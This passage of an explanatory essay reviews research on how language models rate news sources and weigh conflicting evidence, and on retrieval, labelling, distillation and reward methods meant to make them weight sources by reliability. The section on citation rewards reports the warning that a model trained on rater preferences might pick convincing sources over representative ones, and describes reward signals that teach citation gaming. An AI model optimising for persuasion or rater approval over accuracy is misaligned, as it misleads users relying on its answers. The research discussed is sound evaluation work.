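Ashkinaze and colleagues scored models in two ways in one experiment. They took questions with known numerical answers and multiplied each answer by a third, a half, one, two or three to create the claims. They attributed the claims to news sites regardless of the sites' reliability, so the reputable sites were wrong about as often as the others. A model that moved further towards reputable sites would have scored well on their measure of source judgement without getting more answers right. Their other measure, whether models moved towards the truth, avoids this problem, and models did poorly on it. In 21.3% of trials, a model with a wrong answer moved closer to the truth, and in 22.1% it moved further away.

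### Tests with news outlets

Most tests of whether models recognise good sources treat professional ratings as the correct answers. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023, later updated with newer models) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on the web addresses of 7,523 news sites. Each model rated a site's credibility from 0 to 1 or marked the site as unknown. The paper compared the models' ratings with a combination of six sets of human ratings, which largely agreed with one another.

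On the sites that every model rated, the models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.79 on average, but with the human experts' at only 0.50. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models repeat descriptions of outlets from similar training data. If so, a parent who asks three assistants about a website may get three answers based on the same descriptions.

Larger models more often answered that they didn't know an obscure site, while smaller ones tended to make more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. An assistant that opened the page would presumably avoid this mistake.

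Yang and Menczer also told the models to identify as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican. Compared with the experts' ratings, seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning outlets when given no role, and eight did in the Democratic role. In the Republican role, all nine favoured right-leaning outlets. The Independent role brought the ratings closest to the experts'. These models date from 2024, but the result is a reason to test whether an assistant that remembers a user's politics rates sources differently for that user.

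To study how models decide whether a source is reliable, Loru, Nudo and colleagues showed six models the homepages of 2,286 outlets that NewsGuard had rated (*The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, *PNAS*, 2025). The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets but did worse on the reliable ones. Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35% of those. The models wrongly rejected right-leaning outlets more often than others.

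The models did almost as well with only the web address as with the homepage. On a scale that combines false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 with only the address and 0.86 with the page. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. Recognising a name is a reasonable shortcut that human fact-checkers surely use too, but a model that relies on it won't detect when a trusted organisation changes, as the CDC did.

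Loru and colleagues then had 50 people and a set of Gemini agents judge Italian news sites using the same steps. Each participant, human or agent, chose five of six criteria, ranked them, and read the homepage and up to two articles. Both groups put factual accuracy first. The agents also ranked transparency about ownership highly, while people seldom chose it and cared more about tone and writing. Loru and colleagues conclude that models can match experts' verdicts by association instead of by weighing evidence, and call the resulting illusion of knowledge "epistemia".

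The methods clearly differed, but the study's conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The 50 people were not experts, and their verdicts on the 27 sites that both groups judged bore almost no relation to NewsGuard's. The study therefore used professionals as the benchmark for the models' verdicts but amateurs as the benchmark for the models' methods. Professional raters also look at ownership, so on that point the agents were closer to the professionals than the amateurs were.

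Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) found much higher agreement with experts than Yang and Menczer did. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, they tested Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-oss-120b on 27 American and 20 German outlets. The models' credibility ratings correlated with those of the website Media Bias/Fact Check at 0.80 to 0.84 for American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for German ones. One reason for the higher agreement may be that the outlets were well known enough to appear in public surveys.

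Another possible reason is that the models' training data included the ratings. GPT-oss-120b named one of the rating organisations in 1.8% of its explanations, and Llama did so in 0.04%. Mixtral never did, though its training data may still have included the ratings. Neves and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models judged the outlets or repeated published scores.

They also compared the models' credibility ratings of American outlets with the public's. The models' ratings correlated at 0.36 to 0.44 with those of Democrats and at −0.24 to −0.01 with those of Republicans. The experts' ratings were also much closer to the Democrats', so a model that copied the experts perfectly would look left-leaning by this measure. Whether that is bias depends on whether the experts are right, which another set of ratings can't establish.

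### Grading a recommendation when nobody knows the answer

Some questions have no answer key at all. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose grading how widely a recommendation holds instead of whether it is correct. They call this its epistemic warrant. Their method applies to choices between two options and has four steps:

1. Ask the same question ten more times.
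2. Ask it in other words, for example by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse.
3. Ask about narrower cases.
4. Ask about broader or related cases.

A recommendation that changes in either of the first two steps gets "No Warrant". One that first changes in the third step gets "Conditional Warrant", one that changes only in the fourth gets "Basic Warrant", and one that never changes gets "Strong Warrant".

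The parent might ask whether to rely more on Duke's placebo-controlled trial or on a clinic's report about its own patients. The same question could be asked about a narrower case, such as a child without an intellectual disability, and a related one, such as a child with cerebral palsy. If the answer changed for one of these children, the parent would know which detail to ask a doctor about, which is more useful than being told only "75% confident".

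Vardi and Sedoc tested the method on seven models with 100 everyday questions. GPT-5.6 Sol got No Warrant on 25 of them and Llama 3.1 8B on 81. A model's stated confidence was often a poor guide to whether it would keep its answer. Two models were 100% confident in their answers about whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, yet changed them when asked again. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45% confident in its answer about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but never changed it.

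For six of the seven models, people agreed more on recommendations with stronger warrant, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.59. That supports the method for everyday choices, but people can agree and still be wrong, and so can a model. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could get Strong Warrant for everything, and a model that always sided with the more famous source would score very well.

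An obvious remedy is to swap the sources' names and check whether the recommendation stays the same. But Vardi and Sedoc's second step allows only changes that leave the decision the same, and the four views disagree about whether swapping names is such a change. Someone who trusts credentials would say the swap changes the evidence, while someone who judges the evidence directly would say it mostly doesn't.

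Checking a model's confidence levels for contradictions avoids this dispute. For example, a model shouldn't be more confident that a clinic cured 40 children than that it treated 40. Matta and colleagues ran a similar check on a Qwen model, using questions that take two steps to answer. In 31% of cases, the model seemed more confident about the whole question than about the second step alone, with the first already solved. They measured confidence by how often the model's answers agreed when it was asked the same question repeatedly, so some of the contradictions may come from that method.

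### A test that separates the four views

Nobody seems to have tested the four views against each other, but existing experiments supply most of the parts. Schuster and colleagues isolated the effect of a name by using equally plausible facts, and Pradhan and Goley varied a source's role separately from its statistics. A combined test could give one model the same disputes in four versions:

- only the sources' credentials and conclusions
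- only the number of experts on each side and how they reached their opinions
- the evidence and the experts' past results, without names or titles
- everything, with a request to describe the disagreement and give no verdict

The test needs settled, contested and open questions. On settled questions, the auditor can compute a Brier score for the first three versions. On contested ones, the auditor should compare the model's description with a survey of specialists, because the aim is to report their opinions correctly. *ConflictScore* (2026) measures how an answer handles conflicting documents, but it treats all documents as equally reliable. It would therefore reward false balance, because a conspiracy website counts as much as a standard reference work.

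A good answer to an open question is that nobody knows. ConfidenceBench includes "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, but somebody in Madrid knows the answer, so a test of expertise also needs questions that no specialist can answer yet. If a model refuses to give a probability for a claim, the auditor can score the refusal as 50%. Leaving refusals out would inflate the score of a model that refuses whenever a question is hard.

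Comparing the views requires disputes in which credentials and evidence conflict, and each should be right in some of them. The ulcer dispute favours judging the evidence, while fringe physics favours relying on credentials and majorities, because the papers can look convincing to non-specialists. The auditor must also report how common such conflicts are. If judging the evidence is right 20 percentage points more often than relying on credentials when the two conflict, and equally often otherwise, its overall lead is 10 points in a test where half of the disputes are conflicts. The lead falls to 2 points if only a tenth are.

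To test how a model counts experts, the auditor can show it one report from a source that is right 70% of the time, then three copies of that report, then three independent reports from equally good sources. If the claim was 50% likely to be true beforehand, the model's confidence should be 70%, 70% and about 93%. The test works even when nobody knows whether the claim is true.

These results would support each view:

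| View | Supporting result |
|---|---|
| Trust institutions and credentials | When credentials and evidence conflict, the version with only credentials has the better Brier score |
| Follow the majority of experts | The version with the head count does best on settled questions, including those where a leading institution disagreed with most specialists |
| Judge the evidence and the track record | The version without names does best on questions resolved after the model's training, especially when credentials and evidence conflict |
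| Present the disagreement | People who read the description end up with more accurate beliefs than people who read a verdict, and make choices that suit their own values better |

The last row needs human participants, because a description can be accurate and still leave readers thinking that experts are evenly divided. The best view may also vary by subject. For example, an assistant might do best by checking the proof in mathematics and trusting a professional body on drug doses.

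The test has to be large. If a model gives 100 claims a confidence of 80% and 80 of them are true, its real accuracy on such claims could easily be from 72% to 88%. With 400 claims the range is 76% to 84%, and the auditor needs that many for each kind of source. The auditor also needs to repeat every question with nothing changed. The experiment that swapped the prestige of papers did not do this.

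The auditor should put the same questions to the model alone and to the product people use, on the same day. A product with web search can look up settled answers, so some questions should be about trials that haven't reported yet. The auditor can record the product's confidence now and score it when the results come out. For example, the auditor could ask today whether the next controlled trial of stem cells for autism will find a benefit, though the results may take a few years.

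## Training models to weight sources by reliability

If a test shows that an assistant trusts clinics too much, its developer can correct this in several ways. The simplest methods change only which pages reach the model. Others add ratings to the text the model reads, retrain it on examples, or change what earns a reward during training. Methods that change the model itself can alter how it weighs sources, but they are harder to inspect and undo.

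### Filters and scores outside the model

A developer can restrict searches to an approved list of sources. According to *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), a service can trust the documents in a curated collection, but they can't cover every question, while the open web covers almost anything at uneven quality. A parent asking about a clinic that opened last month would probably find nothing about it in a library of medical reviews.

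A less drastic method is to keep every page but rank the reliable ones higher. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply two numbers:

score = similarity to the question × reliability of the source

If a clinic's page has a similarity to the question of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.3, its score is the product, 0.27. A trial report with a similarity of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.9 scores 0.54, so it ranks first even though the clinic's page matches the question better. In a test on 120 health documents, ranking by this score raised the share of suitable documents among the top five from 48% to 72%. However, the test documents carried data that identified the unreliable sources, while a real clinic can make itself look more reliable by calling itself an institute.

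*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds the two numbers instead:

score = α × trust + (1 − α) × similarity

where α sets how much trust counts. If α is 0.5, the clinic scores 0.60 and the trial 0.75. Addition is kinder to trusted pages that are off the subject. A regulator's page with a trust of 0.95 and a similarity of 0.1 would score 0.53, close behind the clinic, while multiplication would give it about 0.10.

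### Truth discovery

Both formulas need reliability scores from somewhere. Truth discovery is a family of methods for estimating them from the sources' own disagreements, usually without an answer key. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe the general procedure:

1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each question, choose the answer whose supporters have the most weight in total.
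3. Give each source a new weight according to how often it supplied the chosen answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, use an example about where computer scientists work. Here are three of its sources and four of its researchers:

| Researcher | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT |
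| DeWitt | Microsoft | Microsoft | Wisconsin |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington |

Source A is right every time. The first vote settles every question except Carey's, where all three sources disagree. On the three settled questions, A gave the winning answer three times, B twice and C once, so a simple version of step 3 gives them weights of 1, 0.67 and 0.33. A's answer for Carey, UC Irvine, therefore beats AT&T and BEA in the second vote, and all four answers are right. The weights become 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and another round changes nothing.

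Now add two more sources, D and E, which copy C. E also makes a mistake of its own about Stonebraker. The three outvote A and B on DeWitt, Carey and Halevy, and step 3 then produces these weights:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are really right | 4/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0/4 |
| Weight after the first vote | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The only perfect source now has a third of the weight of a source that got everything wrong. In the next vote, Wisconsin beats Microsoft by 2.75 to 0.25, so repeating the procedure only entrenches the mistake.

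Dong and colleagues look for copying in shared mistakes. Suppose two sources are each right 60% of the time, and each question has five possible wrong answers. If the sources work independently, they both give the right answer 36% of the time and the same wrong answer

0.4 × 0.4 / 5 = 0.032

or 3.2% of the time. If one of them copies 80% of its answers from the other, these figures rise to about 55% and 33%. A shared right answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by only about 1.5, while a shared mistake multiplies them by about 10. Once a program has found the copies, it can count them as roughly one vote.

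But the program has to identify which answers are mistakes. After the first vote with five sources, C, D and E seem to be mostly right, so the program can't detect their shared mistakes. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) reports this problem with 13 AI agents built on five models. Six agents used Llama 3.2 and were the least accurate. On 160 exam questions, a majority vote was right 62% of the time, but a standard truth-discovery method was right only 50% of the time because it rated the Llama agents as the most reliable.

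Counting all agents built on the same model as about one vote raised accuracy to 72%. This requires knowing only which model each agent was built on, so an assistant could do something similar with news articles that come from one wire service. But the correction backfired when the largest group of agents was also the most accurate, and Berti-Equille found no way to detect this without some known answers. With 20 known answers, choosing the single best agent gave 80.5% accuracy, and this beat every method of combining agents on three of four tests. It helped that the agents' accuracy varied widely, from 43% to 83%. Still, a developer rating websites may do better to pay specialists to check a sample of claims than to refine the voting formula.

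Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, applied truth discovery to AI search. Their system turns claims into questions, answers each question from one source at a time, and runs the voting procedure on the results. When a user later asks a question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable and stops once it has found four with relevant information. Its reliability estimates for real people were quite accurate. It gave one politician 0.18, where fact-checkers had found 17% of the person's claims true, and another 0.54, where they had found 61% true.

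Those politicians' claims had received a lot of press coverage, but Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to specialised subjects, where there is less to check a claim against. Stem cells for autism may be a harder subject than most, because clinics that repeat one another's claims would act like sources C, D and E.

### Labels in the text the model reads

A developer can also put each source's reliability rating beside its text and let the model decide how much weight to give it. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Contexts Are Equal* that models of the time made limited use of such ratings, so they trained models to use them. They marked the documents in about 15,000 examples as high, medium or low in credibility. They then gave GPT-3.5 the right answers, had it write explanations that referred to these ratings, and trained the models to produce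 similar explanations.

One of the tests mixed real news with fake articles that supported wrong answers. The scores, where 1 is perfect, were:

| Model | No labels | Labels only | Labels and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

A model with ordinary instruction training scored 0.38 when it saw the labels, so learning about credibility probably explains only part of the gain.

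The labels in the training examples recorded how closely a document matched the question, not how reliable its source was. Only the news test used source reliability, with every fake article marked low and reputable news sites counted as highly reliable. That test shows that a model can learn to follow accurate labels, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a label is wrong. In Kumar and Chopra's experiment, the words "verified source" overturned many correct answers, which suggests that wrong labels are a real danger. A developer who trains a model to follow labels should include some wrong ones in the training, and should make sure that the model doesn't accept "credibility: high" as a label when a clinic writes it on its own page.

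Later work has mostly looked for better ways to produce the labels. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation* ranks the documents by trust score, then puts the scores in the prompt as labels and tells the model to rely more on documents with high scores. *CrEst* (2025) proposes estimating credibility by weak supervision, which means learning from imperfect signals that are easy to collect instead of careful human ratings.

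The easiest option is to have the model produce its own reliability labels. In a small trial, *ConflictScore* had a model judge how trustworthy its documents were before rewriting its answers, and the model's score on a test of common misconceptions barely rose, from 85.03 to 85.19. Ashkinaze and colleagues got a clearer but still small improvement by asking models to rate reliability first. When they instead told models to combine old and new evidence in proportion to reliability, the models distinguished better between sources but also abandoned more correct answers. They did not train a model themselves, but they have published about 280,000 further questions that developers could use for training.

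### Teaching a model to discount repetition

Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim could outweigh a model's preference for a more credible source. They then trained the model to answer as if the repeated claim had appeared only once.

They started with two copies of the same model. One, the teacher, stayed fixed. The other, the student, had a small set of additional weights that training could adjust. Each training example came in two versions: a plain one, U, with two conflicting tables from different sources, and a repeated one, R, in which one of the tables appeared twice. Training reduced this loss, a number that measures how far the student is from the desired behaviour:

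L = λ × D(teacher on U, student on U) + (1 − λ) × D(teacher on U, student on R)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The first part penalises the student for changing its answers when nothing is repeated. The second penalises it for answering the repeated version differently from how the teacher answered the plain one. Schuster and colleagues set λ to 0.2, so the second part counted four times as much as the first.

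Suppose the teacher gives a newspaper's claim a probability of 65% in the plain version. The student does the same, but falls to 35% when the rival claim appears twice. The first part of the loss is zero, and the second is

0.8 × [0.65 × ln(0.65/0.35) + 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.65)] ≈ 0.15

If training brings the student back up to 60% on the repeated version, the loss drops to about 0.004.

The training data covered only newspapers and private individuals, while the test used governments and social media accounts. Schuster and colleagues also told the trained model to assess the credibility of its sources, so the results reflect both the training and the instruction:

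| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before → after | Preference for the government, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.6 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

The effect of repetition fell by up to 79.2%, while at least 72.5% of the original preference remained. The fix also carried over to kinds of sources that were absent from training, which is a good sign. But the test used only one small model, Gemma 3 4B, which chose between two answers about invented people and things.

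Schuster and colleagues point out that a developer could delete exact duplicates. They didn't test the harder case of one press release in three different wordings. The training examples also never included two independent sources that agreed, so a model trained this way could learn to ignore repetition without learning that three separate trials are better evidence than one. An obvious next step would be to add examples in which independent sources agree, with a target probability that rises by the right amount.

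The loss also treats the teacher's preferences as correct. If the teacher trusts governments too much, the student will learn to do the same, even when other sources repeat the truth.

Models also learn from examples labeled by people, and developers often settle disagreements among the labelers by majority vote. *REALM* (2026) instead records who gave each label and estimates each labeler's expertise during training, so that labels from more reliable people get more weight. This method resembles truth discovery, except that it estimates the reliability of people instead of websites.

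### Rewards for good citations

Developers can also reward a model for using sources well. An early example is WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and collected quotations to support its answers. Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained it partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. They warned that a more capable model might pick sources that raters would find convincing rather than sources that fairly represent the evidence.

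Jacob Menick and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained GopherCite to back up its answers with word-for-word quotations. On one set of factual questions, raters found 80% of its answers plausible and supported. But a quotation can support a false answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the advertising slogan.

More recent systems use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever behavior was rewarded. Bowen Jin and colleagues (2025) used it to train Search-R1, which learns when to search and what to search for. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer matched a known one. This could teach a model about sources indirectly, because relying on bad pages leads to more wrong answers. But a correct answer gets the same reward whether it came from a sales page or a trial, and the method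 can't reward answers to unsettled questions, because there is no known answer to match.

Chengyu Huang and colleagues (2024) also rewarded models for citing passages that supported a statement and reduced the reward for adding passages that didn't. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) trained models on 6,000 sentences that people had labelled by whether they wanted a citation there. This helps a model decide where to put a citation, but not which source to cite.

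If the reward comes from people's votes, how well a model learns to weight sources depends on who votes. In *Search Arena* (2025), ordinary users compared answers, and citations that supported their claims predicted votes about as strongly as irrelevant ones (weights of 0.29 and 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

Researchers seem less impressed by extra citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, with votes from 102 researchers who had access to the cited papers. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that spread its citations over a wider range of papers was 1.8 points more likely to win. A much smaller set of votes from PhD-level raters showed the same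 pattern, and those raters also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

These effects are small, and the two studies used different questions and statistical methods as well as different raters. Neither shows that researchers reward a citation for being accurate. But together they suggest that not all raters prefer more links, and that a company could avoid some of this preference by choosing its raters carefully.

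Companies often replace human raters with models because models are cheaper. Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four models, which couldn't open the cited papers. The same increase in the range of sources made an answer 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely to win with the four models, compared with 1.8 points with the researchers. Skywork, the only one built to score answers for training, penalised extra citations by 12.8 points. A model trained on Skywork's scores would learn to cite a few different papers once each, whether or not they were any good. It would be safer to open each source and reward only the citations that support the sentence beside them.

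### Who rates the sources

Rewarding a model for supported sentences still doesn't determine which sources deserve trust. A company that buys reliability ratings, writes its own or estimates them by voting is making that editorial decision for all its users. Schuster and colleagues write that no hierarchy of sources is perfect for every context. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but warn that official accounts can drown out marginalised people who know more about their own situation.

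Users could also judge which sources are reliable. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) raises a source's score when users report that it contributed to a correct answer and lowers it when they report a mistake. It keeps the scores on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter secretly, but this doesn't make the users' reports accurate. For example, parents can quickly report a wrong address for a clinic, but they can't tell from one child's progress whether the clinic's treatment works.

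Reliability ratings can preserve today's hierarchy of sources after it is no longer deserved, no matter who sets them. An assistant still using a list from October 2025 that December would have trusted the CDC's changed page on vaccines and autism. Hwang and colleagues raise a similar problem with hacked accounts, and say their own scores need periodic updates. New sources have the opposite problem, since a low score can keep them out of search results and deny them the chance to earn a better one. Developers can reduce this problem by regularly testing a random sample of low-rated and unrated sources, without showing the results to users.

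Reliability ratings are better kept outside the model where possible. An editor can change a score in a table in a minute, and anyone with access can see who changed it. A preference in the model's weights is much harder to find and may take new training to remove. Training is better suited to skills that don't depend on which sources are currently reliable, such as recognising copies and checking whether a page supports a sentence.

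Publishing the criteria would let sources and users challenge a rating. Wikipedia's editors already keep a public list of frequently discussed sources that links each verdict to the arguments behind it. But sellers can read the criteria too. If a rating gives points for naming an author and listing references, a clinic can add both in an afternoon. Criteria based on the accuracy of past claims are harder to satisfy this way.

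Ratings should also differ by subject. Wikipedia's list gives Fox News one rating for politics and science and another for other news. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models with several truth-discovery methods, one of which estimates a source's reliability separately for each domain. With separate ratings, a clinic could be rated reliable about its opening hours but unreliable about the effects of its treatment.

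The difficulty is finding enough data. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that nobody has large-scale reliability ratings by type of claim. Checking 100 claims in each of 20 subjects on 1,000 websites would take two million checks, and 100 claims give only a rough estimate of a site's reliability in a subject. Many sites don't publish that many checkable claims. For these, Li and colleagues describe methods that give a range instead of a single score, so that a site with two correct claims out of two doesn't rank above one with 95 out of 100.

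Finally, a company could let users choose whose ratings to use, or how much the ratings count (α in the formula above). This respects people who have reasons to distrust a particular institution, but it could also let a parent who already believes in a treatment exclude everyone who doubts it. A reasonable compromise is to let users change which sources an assistant searches, but not whether it reports what a source actually found. The assistant would also tell users when a setting affects the answer, for example by saying, "Your settings leave out government websites. One of them has a warning letter to this clinic. Would you like to see it?"
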